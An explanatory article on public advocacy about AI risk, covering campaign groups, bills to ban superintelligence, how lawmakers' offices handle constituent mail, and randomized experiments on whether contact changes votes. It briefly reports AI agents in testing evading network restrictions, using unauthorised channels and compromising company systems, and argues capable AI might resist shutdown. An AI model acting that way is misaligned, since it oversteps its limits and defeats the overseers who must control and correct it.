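# Public advocacy on AI risk: contacting officials and correcting misinformation about AI safety

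## What AI risk advocates ask for, and of whom

Public advocacy on artificial intelligence (AI) risk tries to get governments to act on the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Its supporters write to, call and meet elected officials, march, spend money on elections, and try to make what the public hears about AI more accurate. The movement is young. PauseAI UK, now one of its better-known groups, held its first protest in 2023 outside the London office of the AI company Google DeepMind. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that two people came. On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of lawmakers that the world was at a "tipping point" with AI. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) contrasted his remark with President Donald Trump's dismissal of any need for international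 guardrails.

Campaigners who worry about AI risk disagree about how to address it, and some people now campaigning on AI do not have this worry at all.

### Superintelligence and loss of control

Superintelligence is AI that would exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes it as theoretical. Breadth is the key part of the definition because computers have beaten people at particular tasks for decades.

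Lawmakers' proposals differ in which AI systems they cover. The American bill to ban superintelligence, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields and AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An amendment proposed in the British Parliament covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Its definition doesn't mention intelligence, so a system that was excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else might meet it without surpassing people across most fields. People who say they favour a ban on superintelligence may therefore want to ban different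 things.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The argument that superintelligence would lead to it goes roughly as follows. Developers train a modern AI system on enormous quantities of data and then reward it for good performance, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They cannot reliably tell what the system will aim at in situations that the training did not cover. Almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and has more money, computing power and access, so a capable system with a slightly wrong aim would have a reason to resist shutdown, even without malice. People can usually notice and step in when today's systems go wrong, but they might fail to do so with a system that is better than they are at planning, hacking and persuasion.

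Many researchers also worry about speed. If AI systems come to build better AI systems with little human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement, a gap between AI capabilities and human oversight could open before anyone has learned to manage it. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Burnham that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" and that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter. The institute said it was "highly uncertain" whether capabilities will outrun oversight.

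Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in November 2026 that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what they ask of it, if it far exceeded human understanding.

There is some small-scale evidence of AI systems escaping their developers' control. In July 2026, during internal testing at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got round network restrictions, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* lists the episode among those behind the recent alarm. The episode shows that AI agents can break through limits their developers set, but it falls far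 short of a permanent loss of control, since OpenAI could still suspend its training and testing, and did.

Estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity are personal judgements, because there are no past cases from which to calculate it. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance at 10–20%.

### The case against

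Critics first dispute the premise of these warnings. "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in response to one, in a post that Common Dreams quotes. She sees the danger in the people who control the technology, whom she calls "technofascists". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the premise at greater length in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world about as fast as electricity did, because institutions take decades to absorb a new tool, and they think people will keep control by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and security engineering. They argue that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would do harm by concentrating the technology in a few hands and making society less resilient.

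Other campaigners object to which AI risks get attention. Pull The Plug, a British group that planned a march in London for 5 December 2026, organises against surveillance, mass misinformation, the use of copyrighted work to train AI, and the environmental impact of data centres. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* does not include extinction in its list of grievances, and describes "real-life consequences" that people already suffer, with women, racialised people and trans people among the hardest hit.

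Proponents of AI expect it to help cure diseases and speed up science, so they think delaying it would also harm people. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that when the Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban in November 2026, a user who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI-assisted medical research might save him. Trump's argument is about rivalry with China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

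These objections do not fit together well. If superintelligence is a fantasy, nobody can win a race to it, so the president and the physicist cannot both be right. Making the China argument means accepting most of what the campaigners say about how powerful the technology could become. The dispute is over whether a country can safely stop when its rival may not, which is why nearly every campaign for a ban or a pause also asks for a treaty.

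### What the campaigners want

The best-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI doesn't call for any specific action. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence declaring that reducing this risk should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They could all sign partly because it didn't commit them to any law, deadline or change in what the companies did.

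Some advocates want a ban. ControlAI, a non-profit active in Britain and the United States, asks for a global prohibition on developing superintelligence that would bind everyone, including domestic companies and foreign adversaries. It says it does not support policies that leave the extinction risk unchanged, such as moratoriums on data centres. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament in September 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that worked on the technical problem of AI safety for two decades before turning to policy, also wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence through an international agreement.

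A pause, unlike a ban, is meant to end. PauseAI, a network of volunteer groups in several countries, wants governments to stop the training of the most advanced models through a global treaty. One marcher in London told Yeni Şafak that he wanted an "immediate moratorium" until people could do such training safely. The weak point of this demand is how to certify that training has become safe, and a pause with no agreed test for ending it could turn into a ban. The Sanders–Casar bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on lesser advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules.

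A larger and quieter part of the field wants AI development to continue under rules. Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored AI safety bills in California, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group co-founded by the former congressman Brad Carson, work for such rules. Transparency rules would require companies to publish how they handle dangerous capabilities and to report accidents. Audit rules would require outsiders to check those claims. Liability rules would determine who pays when an AI system does harm. Groups in this camp can be unenthusiastic about a ban even when they share the worry behind it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit", but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

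Broader groups have since joined, bringing older complaints about the technology industry. Pull The Plug's march had separate blocs for trade unionists, climate campaigners and students. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Washington the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog, wants hearings with chief executives and laws on social media, AI and data centres together. These groups add supporters but make it less clear what those supporters want. Tom's Hardware notes that concern about electricity bills and noise drives much of the opposition to data centres, so a vote against a data centre is poor evidence that the voter wants to ban superintelligence.

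AI companies now ask for some restraint too, which makes them hard to classify. In November 2026, Altman called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, with the limits rising as safety methods improve. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the same post called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Punto Informatico notes that OpenAI's post mentioned no law. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did ask for legislation. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development among his principles. On paper, these are close to what the transparency groups want and far from a prohibition.

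The main opposition comes from the Trump administration, whose Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, though The Standard notes that it includes some national security measures. Industry associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress fought California's first AI safety bill. Leading the Future, a super PAC founded in 2025 with backing from Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spends on elections to prevent state rules. Super PACs are American committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. In Britain, the government has declined to support Sobel's ban, while Burnham argues for international safeguards.

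### Two routes to a law

Advocates can work on the officials who decide, or on the public to whom officials answer.

In direct lobbying, the first route, advocates meet or write to officials themselves to influence a policy. ControlAI says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. PauseAI's *Tips for effective lobbying* tells volunteers that they don't need a degree in AI to do the same. It advises them to look for a potential "champion" in government, learn whom that person trusts, and keep sending updates after the meeting until they become a regular source of information. It also tells them to say plainly that the situation is an emergency, a much more certain claim than the AI Security Institute made.

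Grassroots lobbying means organising members of the public to press officials on a policy. Much of it now happens through online forms. The Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* finds a visitor's representatives, drafts an editable message, and sends it. The Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* works similarly and lets people choose which issues to stress. ControlAI says it has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages. That figure, like the count of briefings, comes from the campaign and measures effort rather than changes in officials' positions.

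The second route is slower and aims to change what people know about AI and the issue's salience, meaning how much it matters to them compared with other issues. It includes correcting false claims and getting the subject into the news. Campaigners do not control when public interest rises. PauseAI UK reported a rush of new members in September 2026, and its director, Joseph Miller, told Foot that "suddenly the message clicks". He credited a former Anthropic researcher's public warning, which came amid news stories about AI agents hacking companies. Three years of organising had created a group for people to join, but it is hard to say how much that work influenced their decision to join.

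The law limits how charities may use either route. An American charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may lobby only as an insubstantial part of its work. Most such charities can instead choose a formula that caps their lobbying spending at 20% of the first $500,000 of their yearly budget for charitable work, plus smaller shares of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. At most a quarter of the allowed amount may go on grassroots lobbying. Section 501(c)(3) charities may not support or oppose candidates. Explaining a risk to officials without taking a side on specific legislation generally does not count as lobbying. Many charities also set up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby freely, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts as donors to a 501(c)(3) charity can. In England and Wales, a charity may campaign to change the law if the change serves its charitable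 purpose. It may not make political activity its only continuing work or support a party or candidate, and an organisation whose whole purpose is to change the law cannot be a charity. Any campaign group, charity or not, must register with the Electoral Commission if, in the year before a general election, it spends over £10,000 on campaigning that could reasonably seem intended to influence votes.

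### From 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The extinction statement follows in May.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and founds what is now the AI Security Institute.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes an AI safety bill. A year later he signs a narrower one built around transparency.
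- July 2025: the US Senate votes 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.
- February 2026: more than 300 people march past the London offices of AI companies to demand that their chief executives support a pause.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- September 2026: staff at AI companies issue public warnings, and lawmakers introduce bills to ban superintelligence in both London and Washington.

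Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the American elections of 3 November 2026, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The same month, members of both parties in the House formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills. On 21 November, hundreds marched to Downing Street with placards such as "AI is an extinction threat", according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026).

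The British government has since moved towards rules, but not towards the ban. Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its aims, including human control, openness about risks and independent checks. A committee of MPs wants the government to go further, with an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator with power to pause high-risk training, as Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports.

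The ban has not got past committee in Congress. Sanders declared AI a national emergency in the Senate on 2 December, according to Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, and he intends to reintroduce his when the new one convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The Democrats, with whom Sanders sits as an independent, will then have a majority in both houses, but Trump will still be able to veto the bill.

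## What happens to a message in a lawmaker's office

A member of the US House of Representatives represents more than 700,000 people and cannot read all the mail they send. Staff read it, and the member mostly sees counts and summaries. A message about AI risk goes through the same process as one about farm subsidies, and it can be dropped at several points before it reaches the member.

Contacting Congress is fairly common. In a survey by IDEA (2025), a democracy institute at Ohio State University, 22% of respondents said they had shared their views with a member of Congress in the previous year. Half of that group had sent an email, 23% had called a district office and 14% had called the office in Washington. A fifth had used a third-party platform such as an advocacy website, which the Future of Life Institute and other AI campaigners offer.

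### From the inbox to the member

Suppose a woman in Ohio uses a campaign's website to ask her representative to ban superintelligence. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021) describes in detail what happens next. The researchers surveyed 101 senior congressional staff in 2016 and interviewed 18 in 2017.

Her message goes into a database, where staff also log phone calls and letters. If she sent it through an advocacy group's bulk mailing, it reaches a House office by a separate channel called Communicating with Congress. The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices on management, helped develop it so that campaign mail would arrive sorted by office. The separation may also make campaign mail easier to ignore. The first person to open the message is usually a legislative correspondent, a junior staffer, according to The Fulcrum's *How Mail to Congress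 Moves From the Back Office* (2019).

Many offices then use the sender's contact details to screen out people who are not constituents. The staff interviewed all defined a constituent as someone who lives in the member's district or state. Our Ohioan passes this check, but she might not if she wrote to a Texas member who chairs the committee considering an AI bill.

Next, staff label the message by topic and position. In 2017, when Republicans were trying to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's healthcare law, one office used three categories: people who supported the repeal bill, people who opposed it because they wanted to keep the law, and people who opposed it because it didn't go far enough. If the office had used only "for" and "against", it would have grouped the last two together, even though they wanted opposite things. The same could easily happen with AI. If an office's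 only label is "supports AI regulation", it will count a demand for a ban together with a request for safety audits.

Staff compare the number of messages for and against on each issue, most often before a vote or a speech. Some offices give the member regular reports on the busiest issues. For a particular bill, a legislative assistant typically writes a memo, which goes to the legislative director and then the chief of staff. The memo commonly covers the positions of interest groups too, but it doesn't have to mention the messages.

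Even an accurate count may not change how a member votes. One chief of staff and one legislative director described the "vast majority of votes" as "no-brainers", because the member's party and record settle them. Constituents have more influence over which bills a member co-sponsors, which issues the member spends time on, and how the member votes when the parties are internally divided. AI safety may still be an issue where constituents have this influence, since members of both parties formed the House's new AI caucus.

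Finally, staff group the messages on a busy issue and send everyone the same reply, which usually explains the member's position. The Ohioan learns from the reply that someone logged her message. One chief of staff recalled a constituent who answered such a reply by saying they had never written to the office. The constituent had apparently forgotten signing a form email, a message that a campaign writes and many people send nearly unchanged.

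Policy mail also competes with casework, the help that offices give people with problems at federal agencies. Roll Call's *Casework strained to a breaking point, report says* (2026) cites an informal 2024 survey by the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit led by former congressional staff, in which House offices reported averages of 10 to 51 new cases a week and Senate offices reported 40 to 325. For a small office, helping a person whose benefits have stopped is more urgent than answering a letter about a bill.

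On most issues, though, offices hear almost nothing from constituents, so staff seek opinions from stakeholders, the people and organisations that a law would affect. Over time, they return to the ones they trust. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* calls this "provoked petitioning". It favours groups with a local presence and a reputation, such as large employers, unions and chambers of commerce. PauseAI's advice that volunteers should become a regular source of information therefore makes sense, but a new group with a handful of members in a district starts at a large disadvantage.

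### The British case

A British MP has far fewer constituents than a member of the US House of Representatives, with around 73,000 registered voters in a typical seat, but also far fewer staff. Four or five people commonly cover the MP's Westminster office, constituency office and all the casework, while a House member may employ 18 permanent staff.

By firm parliamentary convention, MPs deal only with their own constituents, so their offices ask for a postal address. A person in Bristol who writes to Alex Sobel in support of his superintelligence bill should expect his office to refer them to their own MP. This limits what a national campaign can achieve by focusing on a few sympathetic or powerful MPs. But the sender's own MP can forward the letter to the responsible minister and ask for an answer, so a letter about AI may get a response from the department that writes the policy even if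 the MP has no view on the issue.

Vonnie Sandlan, who runs the office of the Labour MP Graeme Downie, said it no longer replies to "click to write to your MP" campaigns so that staff can concentrate on individual letters, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. This is one office out of 650, and its staff may still count the messages they don't answer.

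### What staff say sways an undecided member

The Congressional Management Foundation has repeatedly asked congressional staff how much different kinds of contact would influence a member who had not yet reached a firm decision. Its *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011) gives answers from 194 staff in late 2010. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017) gives answers from about 190 staff in 2015.

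| Type of contact | "A lot" of influence, 2010 | "Some" or "a lot", 2010 | "Some" or "a lot", 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit from a constituent | 46% | 97% | 94% |
| Individualised email | 19% | 88% | 92% |
| Phone call | 14% | 86% | 84% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 8% | 82% | 83% |
| Form email | 1% | 51% | 56% |

An individualised message is written in the sender's own words and usually gives a personal reason. Staff in 2010 rated such messages almost identically whether they came by email or by post. The foundation's headline numbers combine "some" and "a lot", which makes nearly everything look effective. The "a lot" figures are more useful on their own. Almost half of staff chose "a lot" for visits, and almost none chose it for form emails.

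The 2010 and 2015 surveys don't support the Congressional Management Foundation's claim, in *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress*, that identical form emails are becoming less effective. The share of staff who said form emails had at least some influence rose slightly between the two surveys. Many staff do distrust these emails. In 2010, 53% agreed that most campaigns of identical messages are sent without the constituents' knowledge or approval, and 47% agreed in 2015.

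About three-quarters of the 87 staff who handled mail in 2010 said it helped when constituents explained how a bill would affect the district or gave their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Just under half said the same of a personal story. Extinction would affect every district equally, so people writing about it may do better to mention a local connection, such as a hospital that uses AI or a nearby university that studies its safety.

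Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Congressional Management Foundation Resources* repeats a popular statistic that 70% of staff thought fewer than 50 personalised emails were enough to get their office's attention, while 16% thought fewer than 50 form emails would make the office consider acting on the request. The two figures are not directly comparable, because getting an office's attention is easier than getting it to consider acting.

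The 2016 survey in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* included a better test. The researchers asked staff to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill, and randomly varied the number of letters (2, 20 or 200), whether their wording was similar, and who had sent them. Staff then rated, on four-point scales, how likely they were to mention the letters to the member and how much the letters would matter in their advice.

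Increasing the number of letters from 2 to 20 raised the likelihood of a mention by 0.92 points. Increasing it from 20 to 200 added a further 0.44, which could plausibly be chance, and had no clear effect on the letters' importance. Similar wording lowered the likelihood of a mention by 0.49 points and the letters' importance by 0.46. So a campaign with two supporters writing in a district has good reason to find eighteen more, but less to gain from going far beyond that. However, the groups were small, with 29 to 37 staff for each number of letters, and the bill was imaginary.

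All of this is weaker evidence than a record of how members voted. Staff have a reason to portray their boss as responsive to constituents, and they may not know what changed the member's mind. The foundation's question also applies only to undecided members, and it does not establish how often members are undecided. Only 9.6% of the staff invited to the 2016 survey took part, and those who did may be unusual. Some of the foundation's sponsors also have a commercial interest in the results, including a trade body for associations, many of which organise constituent visits, and Broadnet, which sells technology for telephone town halls. A researcher who assigns contact at random and then looks up the votes does not have to rely on anyone's account of their own motives.

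### A partial view of the district

Contact can affect who members think they represent, even when it doesn't change a particular vote. The political scientist Kristina Miler interviewed more than 80 House members and senior staff and asked which groups in the district had a stake in a given issue. They named fewer than a third of the relevant groups. On health policy, for instance, a member might think of doctors and forget hospitals, patients or insurers.

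How often a group contacted a lawmaker's office was the most consistent predictor of whether the office named that group. If doctors called about once a month and hospital administrators never did, the lawmaker was three times as likely to think of the doctors. Lawmakers were then more likely to take part in committee hearings on behalf of the groups they had in mind. On prominent issues, calls and visits worked better than mail.

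It's hard to be sure how much of this was caused by contact. A group that calls every month may also be larger or better connected, and in Miler's earlier work on healthcare bills, staff were more likely to notice groups that gave money. Still, the finding suggests that AI risk campaigners could realistically aim to get members to think of "constituents worried about losing control of AI" as a group in their district. Few members are likely to do so unless some of those constituents keep getting in touch.

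The people who get in touch are not a fair sample of the district. Miler notes that they are more likely to be white, educated and wealthy. Across three studies in *Preaching to the Choir*, Broockman and Ryan (2016) found that Americans prefer to contact politicians from their own party.

Broockman and Ryan first surveyed people in the 17 states that then had one Democratic and one Republican senator, asking how likely they would be to contact each about Social Security. People favoured the senator from their own party, even when they were writing about a missing benefit payment rather than a political opinion. Because people might not do what they say in surveys, Broockman and Ryan also used two field experiments run by an interest group. Residents of these states were more likely to sign a petition, and to try to call, when the senator shared their party. Finally, they compared House districts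 that one party had barely won with districts it had barely lost, which should otherwise be much alike. People whose party had narrowly lost were less likely to report contacting their representative.

A Republican and a Democrat representing similar places could therefore get different pictures of what their constituents care about from their databases. If an AI campaign's supporters lean towards one party, its messages will go disproportionately to members of that party, and members of the other party may conclude that nobody in their district cares.

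*Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* describes a 2019 study by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes, which used the same survey of 101 staff and found that their estimates of constituents' opinions often differed from polling, even on an issue as prominent as healthcare. Staff with more experience in Congress were no more accurate. Staff considered letters from the employees of a large local company more representative than letters from people who called themselves constituents or members of a citizens' group. They were partly aware of the problem, and only about four in ten thought the letters in the experiment were even somewhat representative. Offices could correct for it with polls but rarely commission any on policy, and one chief of staff said his office lacked the resources.

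### Machine-written mail

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, argue that letters have been informative because they take effort. A hundred people who each spent half an hour writing probably care about the issue. AI systems that write fluent text remove most of that effort and can word every copy differently.

In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested whether lawmakers' offices would treat machine-written letters as real, an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. The researchers gave these as examples to GPT-3, OpenAI's most advanced language model at the time, and had it write new ones. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by the model, to about 7,200 state legislators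 and counted the replies.

Legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the AI-written ones, according to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023). The gap was statistically significant but small. Response rates were virtually identical on gun control and health, but about 4 percentage points lower for AI-written emails on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

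Some of the fakes had obvious flaws. One began "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father", which made at least one legislator suspicious. Others lacked any local detail, and legislators from small districts said they could spot a fake from the sender's name alone. Language models have improved greatly since 2020, so offices can no longer rely on these flaws to identify fakes, and members of Congress represent too many people to recognise names. But a reply is only a rough sign that an office believed a letter was real. An office that sends a standard response to everything will answer real and fake letters alike without anyone reading them closely.

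A constituent who uses a chatbot to help write a letter belongs in an office's tally, but one invented by a campaign does not. An office may be unable to tell the two apart from the text alone, as a dispute in southern California shows. In June 2025, the board of the regional air quality agency voted 7–5 against rules to cut pollution from heating appliances after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them, Canary Media reports. An advocacy software firm, CiviClick, had generated the comments. According to Government Technology, the volume made staff suspicious, so the agency's cybersecurity team asked a small number of the named senders whether they had written or authorised the messages. CiviClick's chief executive said the firm had contacted over half a million people to get the comments. The total doesn't show how many of the senders were real, or whether the comments changed any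 board member's vote.

British offices describe the more mundane problem of long, complicated messages. Hollie Wickens, who has spent a decade handling constituents' cases for a Labour MP, said that half the emails her office receives now involve AI, and that they are denser and harder to follow, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026). Council lawyers say complaints are about ten times as long as they used to be, and some cite foreign or invented law. Most senders are real people with real complaints, but they can now produce twenty pages as easily as two. Staff have to read all twenty, which leaves less time for everyone else's mail.

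Congressional staff have begun using AI chatbots for work that includes managing constituent mail. The House and the Senate have approved ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini for staff, and the House has also approved Claude, according to The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT*, which draws on reporting by The Washington Post. The rules allow staff to draft replies with a chatbot but not to tell it who the constituent is, and most of the staff who spoke to the Post did not know the rules. It's unclear how many offices use AI to sort or summarise messages. A summary could easily leave out the local detail and personal reasons that staff say they value.

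Constituents may not mind getting such replies. Kreps and Maurice Jakesch, also at Cornell, compared people's trust in standard replies, replies written with AI help and replies written wholly by AI. According to the GovLab's summary in *Conversing with Congress*, trust increased when AI made replies more personal and responsive. A more personal reply does not mean that the member gave the message more thought.

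Better prose may not help campaigners much. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions from before and after a petition website offered AI writing help. Raters scored the later petitions as better written and more persuasive, but the petitions did not achieve more. One possible explanation is that polished writing stops impressing people once everyone can produce it. This is only indirect evidence about lawmakers' offices, because petition signers are not congressional staff.

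The consequences are worse for the office's tally of messages. Staff have treated similar wording as a sign that senders made little effort, and they lose that sign when software rewrites each message. They can keep counting every message equally, but then the total partly measures who has the best software. They can instead give all written messages less weight, but that penalises people who wrote their own. Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to rely more on district polls and town hall meetings. Since offices seldom pay for polls, the shift would probably favour people with the time and money to attend meetings in person.

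## Experiments on whether contact changes votes

Staff surveys rely on people's accounts of their own offices. Researchers can avoid this by randomly choosing which legislators a campaign contacts, then looking up what those legislators did. Most of the experiments below took place in American state legislatures and concerned subjects such as smoking, bullying and university funding. Two campaigns that got constituents to email or call appear to have won votes. In four other experiments, lobbyists gave legislators policy information but won no measurable support.

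### Why researchers assign contact at random

Comparing the votes of legislators who heard from a campaign with the votes of those who didn't can mislead, because the two groups usually differ in other ways. Suppose an AI safety group has most of its supporters in San Francisco and Boston. The representatives of those cities get most of its emails and later vote for its bill. They might have voted for it without the emails, because their voters chose people who already agreed with the group.

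Professional lobbying in Congress follows a similar pattern. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), which uses campaign contributions as a stand-in for lobbying contacts, finds that conservative groups are more likely to lobby legislators from conservative districts. Matsusaka (2025) compared legislators' votes on laws with their constituents' votes on the same laws in state referendums. The results mostly fit the theory that legislators represent their voters because voters elect people who share their views. They give little support to the theory that legislators do so to win re-election, which suggests that hinting at the next election in a letter may not help much.

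The bias can also hide a real effect. If a campaign writes only to hostile members, most of them will vote no, so its emails will look useless even if they changed a few minds.

*Do constituent contacts trump lobbying?* uses the correspondence of six Missouri legislators to test whether pressure from constituents matters more than lobbying or donations. Even an exact record of who wrote to the legislators doesn't show how they would have voted if nobody had written.

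Comparing votes before and after a campaign can also mislead. *Talking to Congress*, a review from a project at the AI Safety Camp research programme, gives the example of a 1985 bill to clean up hazardous waste. The House first replaced a strong version with a much weaker one. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, then mobilised its members in more than 200 districts, and after five months the House passed a stronger bill by 391 votes to 33. The campaign may well have caused this, but the House had passed a similar bill by a large majority a year earlier, so many members probably needed little persuading.

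Random assignment removes this bias. Researchers randomly divide a list of legislators into a treatment group, which the campaign contacts, and a control group, which it doesn't. Legislators' party, ideology and past votes then don't affect whether the campaign contacts them, so on average the two groups would have voted the same way without the contact. If their votes differ by more than chance would explain, the contact is the likely cause.

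Campaigns rarely reach everyone they try to contact, so researchers usually report the intention-to-treat effect. This is the average difference in outcomes between everyone assigned to a treatment and everyone assigned to none, whether or not the campaign delivered it. Suppose a campaign assigns 100 legislators to receive calls and 100 to receive none, but reaches only 80 of the first group. If 55 of the 100 assigned to receive calls vote yes, compared with 47 of the other 100, the intention-to-treat effect is 8 percentage points.

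That figure includes the 20 legislators the calls never reached. Dropping them would bias the comparison, because offices that don't answer the phone may be busier or more hostile than the rest, and nobody knows which offices in the control group would also not have answered. If calls work only when they get through, their effect on the 80 legislators reached is 8 divided by 0.8, or 10 points. A campaign deciding how to spend its money should care more about the 8-point figure, since its next round of calls will miss some offices too.

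Legislators can still talk to each other after being randomly assigned to groups. If one who got calls persuades a colleague in the control group, support rises in both groups and the experiment understates the calls' effect.

### Two campaigns that won votes

Daniel Bergan, who studies advocacy at Michigan State University, ran the New Hampshire experiment with a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces. As he explains in Bridge Michigan's *Want tougher gun laws?*, he randomly chose which legislators the campaign would ask constituents to email. *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a digest by the American education advocacy group 50CAN, reports that the experiment included 120 legislators. New Hampshire has 424 legislators, so most took no part.

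In *Ask the expert*, Bergan (2023) reports that the emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points. That is a large effect for so little contact. Legislators received about three emails each, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good efficiently. The post also includes a guess that most were form emails, which congressional staff rate as the weakest kind of contact. One explanation for the effect is that each New Hampshire representative has only about 3,000 constituents, so three emails on one bill may stand out.

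Bergan suggested in his original 2009 paper that phone campaigns might do even better than email (the paper's conclusion is reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, 2009). He tested phone calls in Michigan in 2011 with Richard Cole, a colleague at Michigan State. They worked with a health charity that wanted every public school in the state to have an anti-bullying policy (*Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole, 2015). The bill was named after Matt Epling, a teenager who had killed himself after an assault by older students.

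A consulting firm phoned people in the districts of randomly chosen legislators, read them a short script about Matt's death and the bill, and asked whether they would urge their legislator to vote yes. The firm connected those who agreed directly to the legislator's office. It aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each legislator in the treatment groups, spread evenly over two weeks, and none to the control group.

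The experiment covered all 148 members of the legislature, few enough that chance could have put more of the bill's likely supporters in one group. Bergan and Cole therefore sorted legislators by party, chamber, committee, sponsorship of the bill and past voting before assigning them to groups. They then compared the groups and found no significant differences.

Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. The number of calls made no detectable difference. Bergan (2015) suggests in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that state legislators hear so little on most issues that a handful of calls is enough. This roughly matches the staff experiment with imaginary letters, in which the first twenty letters mattered most. But the Michigan groups were small, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference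 between the effects of 22 and 65 calls.

For the same reason, we can't conclude that calls work equally well on all legislators. Bergan and Cole tested whether the effect varied with ten characteristics of the legislators, including gender and the closeness of their last election. Only party showed a significant difference, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for running ten tests.

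The callers had not organised themselves, and many may have had no opinion on the bill until a stranger read them the script. A legislator would have been wrong to take twenty calls as a sign of spontaneous concern in the district.

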